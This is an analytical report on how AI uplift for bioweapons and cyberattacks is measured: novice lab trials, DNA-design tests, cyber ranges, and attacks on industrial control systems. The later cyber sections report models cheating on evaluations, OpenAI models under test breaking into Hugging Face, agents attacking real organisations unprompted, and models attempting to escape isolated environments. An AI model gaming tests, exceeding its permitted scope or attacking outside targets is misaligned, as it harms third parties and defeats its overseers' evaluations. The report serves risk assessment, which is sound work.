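The group with models also got further on tasks that they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17.) The steps depend on each other, because everyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A few extra people who started a task could therefore put their group ahead at every later step. This makes the lead much weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, in which case a lead on at least 21 would occur by chance about once in 180,000 trials. A more cautious analysis, which accounts for the order of the steps, puts the probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

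The clearest gain was in growing cells, where people with access to models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. The difference in final success rates, 69% against 55%, narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% against 63%, but that comparison is less reliable because whether people dropped out may have depended on how their work was going.

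Partial progress could matter a great deal for a real attacker, who would not have to stop after eight weeks. Someone who has reached the last step may only need more attempts. However, the model group fell behind on only one step, completing the DNA task, so getting further did not always lead to a finished product.

### The tacit-knowledge dispute

In a trial with models from the same period, novices working on screen had about four times the odds of a correct answer when they used AI. Tacit knowledge is an obvious explanation for the smaller effect in the laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI can contribute less, at least for now, if the hard part of making a weapon is practical skill rather than finding information. Biologists learn much of that skill by watching others, even for tasks as basic as moving liquid from one container to another.

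Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that experiments with viruses often fail, and that a textbook alone can't teach someone to work out what went wrong and fix it next time.

Some of the participants' behaviour fits this account. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells or careful handling look like. During the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

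RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* takes the opposite view, concluding that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. The researchers questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance. These dialogues are reasonable evidence that the models could explain a good deal of practical know-how, but weak evidence about novices, because no novice had to ask the questions, recognise a wrong answer or carry out the work.

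The trial's results for individual tasks fit poorly with a simple version of the tacit-knowledge account. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it alone, and it was the task on which models seemed to help most. Models gave no visible advantage in assembling DNA, although much of that task is choosing the right pieces on a computer. If manual skill had been the main limit on how much models could help, the results should have been closer to the reverse.

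Hong and colleagues offer two other explanations. As in the on-screen trials, novices may not have known enough to spot wrong answers. They may also not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Four in ten never uploaded an image, for instance, though a photograph is an easy way to show a model what has gone wrong.

If poor use of the models was the main problem, people who used them more should perhaps have done better. Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at growing cells, but the estimate is very imprecise (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73). People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

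### Where participants with models failed

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which used conversations and laboratory notebooks from the trial's DNA task to examine what the models had told participants. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right components from a list and decide how to join them. Both choices are purely computational, so a model should be able to help with them as well as it can with a written test.

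Of the 60 people with models who requested any materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the correct ones, which made this step look easy. Only 12 of those 56 went on to succeed, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench, and lack of practical skill seemed the likely reason.

Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many of the 56 people had requested several components, only some of which were right. So they checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

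| Progress of the group with models on the DNA task | Participants | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components in their last attempt | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

On this count, 31 of the 65 people who failed made a last attempt that could not have worked however skilfully they carried it out. Another 17 never requested materials, and the remaining 17 had a sound design but failed at the bench. Of the people who started bench work with a sound design, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

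The transcripts link many of these failures to the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had also reported that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests sooner than the others, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

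This is a serious objection to using the trial as proof of a tacit-knowledge barrier, but it does not show that the barrier is absent. Among participants with a sound design, 59% failed at the bench, a higher failure rate than at any other stage. Choosing the wrong components stopped more people in total only because that stage came first, so more people reached it. If the other failure rates had stayed the same, perfect component choice would have multiplied the number of successes by 1.8, and perfect bench work would have multiplied it by 2.4.

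The 41% is also uncertain, since it comes from 29 people and has a 95% interval of about 26% to 59%. The people who made the right choices may have been more careful or more able than the rest, so the others might have done worse at the bench even with the right components. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can tell how the others would have done, and they call 41% an upper bound on the success rate.

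If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the DNA task, compared with 18% of the internet group. Better advice on this step could have produced a substantial uplift on a task where none was visible.

The effect on the main result would have been smaller. Only 18% of the group with models produced the virus, so even with perfect results on the DNA task, no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks, unless the time saved had helped them with other tasks. That limit is still nearly three times the internet group's completion rate, but reaching it would have required everyone who produced the virus to assemble the DNA as well.

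The argument that wrong advice explains the missing uplift has a gap, because the breakdown covers only people with models. Only 14 of the 76 people in the internet group, who had no model, completed the DNA task, so people with bad AI advice can't have been the only ones who chose the wrong components. The safest reading is that the models could have given their users an advantage at this step but didn't.

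### Newer models and the design step

If manual skill was the main obstacle, a model with better knowledge of DNA should make little difference to novices, but if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, uplift should grow as the advice improves.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the transcripts. A 2026 model recommended the right components and method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. The newer models also handled poorly written prompts much better. This second improvement may matter more for novices, who often leave out detail an expert would know to include. On this evidence, Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

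RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) found a similar change on a related design problem. It tested whether eight models, acting as agents, could design DNA for production on a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA to order. All eight produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts.

According to a summary of *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), the main target was the gene for a harmless fluorescent protein. The agents had to recognise that the full gene was too long for the machine to make in one piece, and then design shorter pieces that would join correctly. Models released before GPT-5, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, consistently overlooked one design requirement. The error would have kept the pieces from joining, though a few lines of code could have fixed it. GPT-5, Claude Opus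 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met every criterion, including expert review.

Active Site's participants used models including Claude Opus 4 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. RAND's design problem differed from the trial's, so its results can't show which participants would have succeeded with a later model. The results do make it more plausible that mid-2025 models had a general weakness in this kind of design work, and that developers had largely overcome it within months.

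RAND's researchers also built one of the designs in the laboratory. An agent running on o3 designed DNA for the fluorescent protein and wrote a laboratory procedure that needed only minor changes. The researchers put the gene into bacteria, which glowed green under ultraviolet light. Since o3 usually made the design error, this success probably shows what it could do in a good attempt rather than what a user could rely on. The people doing the laboratory work were also professionals who knew which changes the procedure needed.

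Refusals make the results harder to interpret. The study included a second target, part of an influenza virus, and four of the models (Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) refused every request about it. Claude Opus 4 and o3 even refused about half of the requests about the harmless protein. RAND's researchers warn against treating these refusals as effective protection, because they did not seriously try to get around them and a person working with the agent might have succeeded.

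### What a trial with 2026 models would add

Neither study tested novices using a newer model in a laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues can show that a 2026 model answers correctly where an older one was wrong, but not that the participant would have followed the answer, done the work competently and completed the tasks that followed. RAND's agents worked without a human partner, so their results don't measure uplift.

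Newer models may also still be weak at later stages of the work. The 2026 agents that Reilly and colleagues tested rarely picked the right next experiment. A novice whose first attempt fails needs that kind of help, so someone given correct advice about components could still get stuck on troubleshooting.

Automation might also weaken the practical barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment, so the person making the request needs less practical skill. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals. Turner notes that the work doesn't establish that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system.

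As of mid-November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study, and suggests extending the method to people with more training, such as doctoral students, and to other skills, such as chemical synthesis. Testing people with more training would raise the baseline and make an effect easier to detect, but the results would apply to them rather than to novices.

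A repeat of the trial would need its own internet-only group. Comparing new participants using 2026 models with the 2025 internet group would mix the effect of the models with any differences in the people, the laboratory or the staff. The repeat would also need to be larger, or to use outcomes that more people can reach. Far more participants succeeded at growing cells than at the full sequence, but reliably detecting a difference like the one in 2025 (69% against 55%) would still take about 200 people per group.

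## Cyber tests, from puzzles to simulated networks

An attack on a computer network needs no laboratory, and an AI agent can study a target, write a program and run it by itself. Evaluators can therefore test far more of a threat pathway directly in cyber than in biology. They use three kinds of test: knowledge questions, short tasks with a single goal, and cyber ranges that simulate whole networks.

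### What each kind of test leaves out

Knowledge questions, such as those in WMDP's cybersecurity section, are the quickest tests to run. A model can answer them without running a program, reading an error message or changing a plan that has failed. As in biology, a high score is weak evidence of danger, though a low score is somewhat reassuring.

Most short tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles (CTFs). The designers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes 70 tasks that the institute uses for comparisons over time. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 require roughly one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten.

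Puzzles are easy to score, but a correct flag doesn't show how the model got it. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators need to read the record of a run before they count a solved puzzle as evidence of skill. Puzzles also come with the assurance that the system has a flaw and that somebody has solved the puzzle before, which real attackers often lack.

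Vulnerability tasks use real software. The model has to find or exploit a flaw that developers have already fixed, preferably one that wasn't in its training data. Real software makes these tasks somewhat less artificial, but a working exploit is still only one step in an attack.

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine the steps of an attack. Experts build a simulated network with a series of weaknesses, and the model has to exploit them in order, keeping track of what it has learned and recovering from its mistakes. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, built a benchmark of this kind because models often did well on separate tasks but failed to sequence them. Those failures suggest that tests of separate tasks overestimate the operational risk, since a model that can do every step but can't combine them is less dangerous than its scores imply. Irregular's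 *CyScenarioBench* concludes that such tests underestimate the risk, which would be true if a model could find a way around a step it had failed when tested on it alone.

### How quickly the puzzles saturated

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time a year later. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* (2026) describes AISI's test of GPT-5.5 a few weeks after that, which gave pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's score differed by 4.4 percentage points between the two reports, more than the 2.8-point gap between the models, so these scores don't establish which model is better at the puzzles.

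GPT-5.5 also took about ten minutes to solve a puzzle rated at 12 hours of expert work. Such ratings are a poor guide to how much time defenders would have to react.

By one account, public benchmarks saturated even earlier. David Slater co-founded Armadin, which uses AI to attack clients' systems and find their weaknesses. He told Axios that Armadin's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by the last quarter of 2025 the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) adds that Armadin had used extra training and human expertise. Its results therefore show what a skilled company could get out of AI, which may be well beyond what an ordinary user could. Slater also has a commercial interest in people believing that AI attacks are outpacing the usual tests. But Irregular's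 *Introducing SOLVE+* also finds that many benchmarks of specific cyber tasks are starting to saturate, and AISI's longest puzzles no longer separate the best models.

Models were further from saturating hard vulnerability tasks. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the former U.S. AI Safety Institute, jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. One benchmark had 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws. Leading US models produced a full exploit in 20 of them, and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026).

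### Results on "The Last Ones"

The range with the most published results is "The Last Ones", which AISI built with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run.

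| Model | Result published | Runs completed | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0% to 45% |

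The intervals treat the runs as independent, and they are wide because ten runs is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference at least as large as three completions versus six would arise by chance about 37% of the time. Better evidence that the newer version had improved comes from AISI's second range, which includes industrial equipment and which the earlier version had failed to complete. AISI reports three completions for GPT-5.5, whereas the first report on the model listed two.

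AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could by itself attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access to them. AISI did not claim that the model could attack well-defended networks. The range has no defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

Within a few months, Kimi K3, a model that anyone can now download, had also completed the range once. It did so before Moonshot released its weights, the numbers that let other people run the model on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026). An attacker who has the weights can run the model where no developer can monitor it or ban the user, and can often train away its refusals.

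Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, which is statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.5's three, but it produced no exploits in 41 tasks, far behind GPT-5.5's 20. The most likely explanation for the difference is that success on the range depends on persistence and planning using known types of weakness, while the exploit tasks require a more specialised skill. The exploit result matters more to an organisation that keeps its software up to date.

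Two other downloadable models did less well. AISI found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. According to AISI, a model may stall like this because it lacks the skill for that step or because it can't sustain a long piece of work. The cause would affect forecasts, since a user who knew the missing technique could help the model past a single hard step.

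As of mid-November 2026, AISI appears not to have published newer models' completion rates on this range. It has since compared an existing range with a new one, in the tests that led to the incident described below.

### Steps, completions and token budgets

AISI publishes both the average number of steps a model completes and the number of runs it finishes. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, which makes the newer model look a little over a third better. The gap looks larger when measured by completed runs, since Mythos Preview finished three and Opus 4.6 finished none.

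Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps also combines two very different kinds of run. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, contributing 96 of the roughly 220 total. The other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. That comparison is unfair to Mythos Preview because it uses only its seven worst runs, but it shows that 22 steps was not a typical result.

Completion rates rise much more steeply than skill at single steps. If each of the 32 steps had the same chance of success, q, and the steps were independent, the chance of finishing would be

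completion rate = q³²

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

A gain of about two percentage points per step would raise the completion rate from three in ten to six in ten. The formula is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and one that a model can't do at all stops every run. But it shows why a test of single steps could miss a large change in what a model can finish. AISI sees cyber skill emerging as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). If that is right, general scores should rise along with cyber skill, but a small rise in those scores could accompany a big jump in completed attacks.

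For models that never finish, the average number of steps completed is more useful than the completion rate, which is zero whether a model stalls at step 5 or reaches step 31. But the average doesn't measure the share of the work done, because the last 16 steps may take much more skill than the first 16.

Both measures depend on how many tokens the evaluators allow. An agent uses tokens to read its programs' output and reason about what to try next, and the run ends when it reaches the limit, even if the task is unfinished. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied how scores change with the token limit on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones and a set of 71 cyber puzzles. For the puzzles, they used records of runs of up to 50 million tokens, in which the model was told whether it had solved the task but got no hint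 about partial progress. This feedback is fair for most attacks, since intruders can usually tell whether they have got in.

Larger token budgets raised the cyber scores substantially, and newer models usually gained more from them. A test with a tight limit can therefore understate both the best model's ability and its lead over the previous one. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the range when it reached 100 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to measure its full ability. McFadyen and colleagues also used simple methods, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can get from a model.

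They suggest that scores at high budgets are informative about well-resourced attackers, and scores at low budgets about attackers with less money. At 2026 prices, however, many attackers with less money could also afford high budgets. AISI calculated from the developers' advertised prices that a run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the puzzles, AISI found that runs at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average. Testing is expensive because evaluators need to run many tasks many times, but an attacker may need only one success.

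### Cost, detection and defenders

Slater told Axios that the next generation of tests should measure how much effort and money an attack takes. A simple version is

expected cost per success = cost per run / completion rate

A model that costs $85 per run and succeeds in three runs out of ten costs about $283 per completed attack on average. A model that costs $1.19 per run and succeeds in only one run out of a hundred would cost about $119 per completed attack. The second model would most likely fail every run in a test of ten, so it would look harmless.

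This arithmetic assumes that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the tokens it uses. On a real network, failed attempts can alert the defenders, who may then permanently fix the vulnerability. The chance of detection also accumulates within a single run. If each of the 32 steps carried an independent 2% chance of an alarm that ends the attack, a completion rate of 60% would fall to 31%. At 5% per step, it would fall to 12%. A model might avoid some of these alarms by working more quietly, but the range gives it no reason to, so the results don't show whether it could.

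Real networks are also larger and messier than a range of 20 machines, with years of irrelevant files, half-abandoned systems and ordinary traffic. Irregular says a full operation can take an expert weeks or months, compared with the 20 hours AISI estimates for The Last Ones. Slater thinks current tests cover "the most bare bones fundamentals" and are very far from showing whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

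A test can include an opponent by having teams attack each other while keeping their own identical systems running. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports what it calls the first empirical study of autonomous agents in this kind of competition. An agent's score depends partly on how good its opponents are, so scores are harder to compare across competitions. AISI expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and it plans ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

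When a range includes defenders, the results also depend on what tools they have. If AI improves defence as well as attack, testing a 2026 model on a range with 2024 defences would exaggerate the danger it poses.

### Uplift to a human attacker

An agent's success on a range shows what it can do alone. Most evaluations of AI on cyber puzzles leave out human players, as Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. These evaluations therefore don't measure what a person gains from using AI.

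RAND's randomised trial of cyberattack skills is the main exception. Between September 2025 and January 2026, participants attempted three complete attack chains, half with AI tools and half without. The tools included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. RAND found mostly insignificant uplift in completing the chains, and almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical backgrounds. If about half of the 157 participants were novices, each condition had around 39 of them, and the margin of error on their 18-point gain could be as large as 22 points. The trial was therefore too small to determine whether novices gained more. RAND also reports that novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that difference was also not statistically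 significant, and the comparison includes only people who finished, who may have differed in ability between the two groups.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. RAND interprets these early gains as a mixture of basic skill and motivation to continue. Early help adds little to the chance of completing a pathway if the later stages remain nearly impossible, which may be why the novices' gains disappeared on the harder chains. It could still lead more people to make a serious attempt.

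Refusals also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half had to follow up three or more times. The trial measured uplift from models with their safeguards on, unlike the laboratory trial in biology.

RAND researchers soon retried the same challenges with newer models. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs its own programs, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while participants in the original trial had eight hours. The researchers gave it plain instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

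This is strong evidence that the trial's result no longer describes what is possible on those challenges. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the newer models also ran as agents, while the trial's participants used chatbots and had to understand the advice and carry it out themselves. Running the 2025 models as agents would have shown how much of the difference came from the format.

One agent also used what a different model had already done to the target. Sperisen and colleagues see this as a warning to organisations that clean up only partly after an attack. It also distorts the measurement, because an agent that starts from another model's progress will appear faster and cheaper than it is.

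The retest did not include novices using Claude Code, so it is not an uplift trial. Still, it is easier to infer uplift from a model-alone score here than in biology. If an agent can complete a task from instructions that anyone could write, then anyone who can install it, pay for it and direct it at the target can complete the task too. For someone who would otherwise have failed, the uplift is nearly equal to the agent's success rate. An expert who could have done the work anyway saves time instead, perhaps 20 hours per network, and could use it to attack more networks. The scores still don't show whether attackers could obtain what the tests provide, above all the initial access.

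Competition data suggest a different pattern of who benefits from AI. Hack The Box, a security training and contest company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. Experienced teams did considerably better with AI and less-skilled teams did worse, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The teams were not randomly assigned, so those that used AI may have differed in other ways. Beginners who direct an agent badly may also do worse than those who let it work without interference, much as novices in the on-screen biology trials overruled correct answers.

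### Attacks on real organisations during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack only with real effort. AISI later disclosed that agents in its own range tests had tried to attack real organisations without being instructed to.

The Hugging Face attack provides a kind of rule-in evidence that no cyber range can, because the target was a working company whose staff fought back. It shows that models can get into at least one such organisation's systems. It can't show how often they would succeed, because nobody chose the target to be representative and there is no count of comparable attempts. It also doesn't measure uplift, because no human attacker was trying to break in.

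AISI's incident is more useful as evidence about defences. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* (2026) reports that the attempts failed and that a person caught one of them. AISI asked for caution in interpreting the attempts because its own test design had encouraged them. Across 122 runs with seven models, it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Ordinary customers don't get a model set up this way, although someone who downloads a model could run it like this.

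Those conditions were meant to make the test realistic, since a human attacker would also have internet access. Cutting an agent off from the internet protects outsiders but also removes tools an attacker would use, so the score may be too low. Slater told Axios that models are getting better at attempting to break out of isolated environments, which makes even a closed test harder to run safely.

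## Power-grid compromise

A power company runs at least two kinds of computer network. Staff use the office network for email, billing and planning. The operational technology (OT) network runs the physical equipment and includes the industrial control systems that control plants and substations. An intruder in the office network can steal files or lock computers, but can't cut the power without also reaching a control system and knowing what to do there.

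Most cyber ranges, including AISI's newest, simulate only an office network. Two OpenAI models solved AISI's newest range in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Success on such a range is evidence about the first part of an attack on a grid.

### The two stages of an attack on a control system

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides a serious attack on a control system into two stages. The paper is meant for defenders and adapts a model that analysts at Lockheed Martin published in 2011 to describe attacks on ordinary networks.

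Stage 1 resembles espionage. The attacker researches the target, gets into a network, sets up a way to return and collects information. Companies often keep a lot of information about their control systems on the less protected office network, and an attacker may also steal it from a supplier. Stage 1 ends when the attacker breaks into the control system.

In Stage 2 the attacker develops an attack for that particular installation, tests it and carries it out. Attacks on control systems differ most from ordinary intrusions at this stage, because engineers design each control system around the process it runs. The attacker has to understand both the system and the process well enough to predict what a change will do and how the safety systems will react. Assante and Lee also think that an attacker who wants a reliable effect has to test the attack on similar or identical equipment, which may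 mean buying some. Defenders can't see most of this work, and it can leave a long gap between the two stages.

The difficulty of Stage 2 depends on the effect the attacker wants. Interrupting a control system is much easier than manipulating the process it controls in a planned way, and keeping the ability to attack again is harder still. Some control equipment is so sensitive that an intruder who is only exploring could disrupt it by accident. An unskilled attacker can therefore cause some disruption without completing Stage 2, but can't choose how much or predict how long it will last.

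An attacker who wants a lasting blackout therefore needs access to the control network, knowledge of the particular installation, equipment to rehearse on, and a way to keep the power off while the utility's staff try to restore it. Assante and Lee's model ends with the attack, so it barely covers the last requirement, but the Ukrainian cases suggest it matters greatly.

### The attacks on Ukraine's grid

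On 23 December 2015 attackers cut power to roughly 230,000 customers in Ukraine. It was the first publicly known cyberattack to cause a blackout, according to the programme of the *SANS European ICS Security Summit* (2016). By most public accounts, the attackers had been in the networks of three regional power companies for at least six months.

Malware helped the attackers prepare, but the SANS Institute stresses that it did not cause the outage. The attackers cut the power themselves, using the access they had gained. A test of whether a model can write malicious software would therefore have covered part of their work but missed the months of study and the decisions they made on the day of the attack.

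Staff restored power within about one to six hours, largely by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. A third, in October 2022, coincided with Russian missile strikes on energy infrastructure across the country, so its separate effect is hard to measure. The attackers had been in the target's network since June or earlier.

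The attackers behind the 2015 and 2016 outages had the time and resources of a state. They gained access and knew enough about the installations to cut the power, but they couldn't keep it off for long. For attackers like these, the main obstacle to a long blackout may be manual recovery. However, the evidence comes from one country, where staff could run the grid by hand. A utility that depends more on automation, or has fewer people to send out, might take longer to recover.

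### "Cooling Tower"

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial equipment as well as ordinary computers. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. As in AISI's office range, the model starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders.

The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested, in April 2026, could not complete the range. AISI cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because it got stuck on the sections that use ordinary computers before its industrial skills could make a difference.

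AISI reported in May that a newer version of the model was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true completion rate is again very uncertain.

The completion rate combines two chances:

completion rate = chance of passing the ordinary sections × chance of then passing the industrial sections

If the completion rate is 30%, the model's chance of reaching the control network and its chance of succeeding once there must each be at least 30%, but either could be as high as 100%. The model might handle the industrial equipment perfectly whenever it reaches the network, or it might reach the network every time and usually fail there. AISI could distinguish these possibilities by reporting where the seven failed runs stopped, or by starting some runs inside the control network.

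The same version finished AISI's 32-step office range twice as often as the seven-step Cooling Tower, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. If the steps within each range were equally hard and independent, the model's success rate per step would be about 84% in Cooling Tower and 98% in the office range. With so few runs, the difference in completion rates could also be chance.

Even a model that completed Cooling Tower every time would have shown only that it could attack an undefended control system. To cause a large blackout, an attacker usually has to disrupt several parts of a grid at once and then contend with the grid's operators.

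### Other tests on operational technology

Researchers can't safely practise on a working power station. *ICS-SimLab* (Brown, Pham and colleagues, 2025) notes that using an operating control system for research is impractical and sometimes hazardous, and presents software that simulates one. Other groups use real equipment in an isolated laboratory.

The most realistic published test on real equipment comes from Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy that sells cybersecurity services. It built an isolated network resembling a factory's, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the company used two leading models, which it did not name. The models received the network's boundaries and general directions, but no engineering documents.

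The models met all eight goals Booz Allen set. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that in one run a model got from the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes, and that in another test a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it. A skilled engineer could have done most of what the models did, but the models did it much faster and combined work that would usually take several specialists days.

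These results weaken the idea that control equipment is too unfamiliar for general models to use. They are weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed, since meeting each goal once doesn't establish a success rate. People had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect. They may have stopped mistakes that would have damaged equipment or exposed an unsupervised attacker, so the test may overstate how well the models would do alone.

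Firewalls and network segmentation slowed the models down, one controller at first refused a stop command, and a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely, but the models often found another way. A factory also differs from a grid because moving a robotic arm is a physical effect in itself, while a change at one substation may not affect customers if power can reach them by another route.

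In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested whether AI could help defenders reconstruct known attacks. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to carry out attacks on a detailed model of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, this took three hours, and the laboratory estimated that experts would have needed several weeks. No second team did the work without AI to check that estimate.

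The time saved could help an attacker rehearse, because someone who can test an idea in hours can try many more of them. But the researchers already had the model plant and had built software that let Claude act on its network. Anthropic says it could not have done the experiment without the laboratory's expertise and equipment. An attacker would need substitutes for both, and AI does little to supply the physical equipment.

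#### Tests of knowledge and planning

Researchers have also built benchmarks specifically for power equipment. *CritBench* (2026) covers digital substations, where protection and control devices communicate over a network. It argues that existing cyber benchmarks assume standardised computing environments and miss the constraints of operational technology. Its 81 tasks range from reading configuration files to interacting with live machines, and the models get special tools for communicating with the equipment. These tools make the test a better measure of what a well-prepared attacker could get out of a model, but they also mean that a score measures the model and the tools together.

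A benchmark of this kind tests general knowledge of substations. An attacker also needs to know how the target substation is connected, what its operators normally see and which customers depend on it. A model can't recall information that nobody has published, though it could help an intruder interpret stolen documents.

Frenos, which sells industrial security, tested how well ten models could plan attacks on water and power systems. The test included 2,520 attempts to write a complete plan. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of their attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best foreign model that anyone can download and 5.2% for the best American one.

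Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* puts the rate of full success much lower, at 17.9% to 31.9% for the three strongest models. If both sets of figures refer to the same plans, about 19% to 36% of the workable plans were fully successful. Frenos said that the models sometimes skipped essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. An attacker who followed such a plan would fail at the missing step, so the lower figures are the better measure of danger.

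Yeni Şafak interprets the gap between commercial and downloadable models as a sign of weak safeguards. That doesn't follow from the scores. The commercial models did better, so their safeguards evidently didn't stop them from answering, and the downloadable models may have been less capable.

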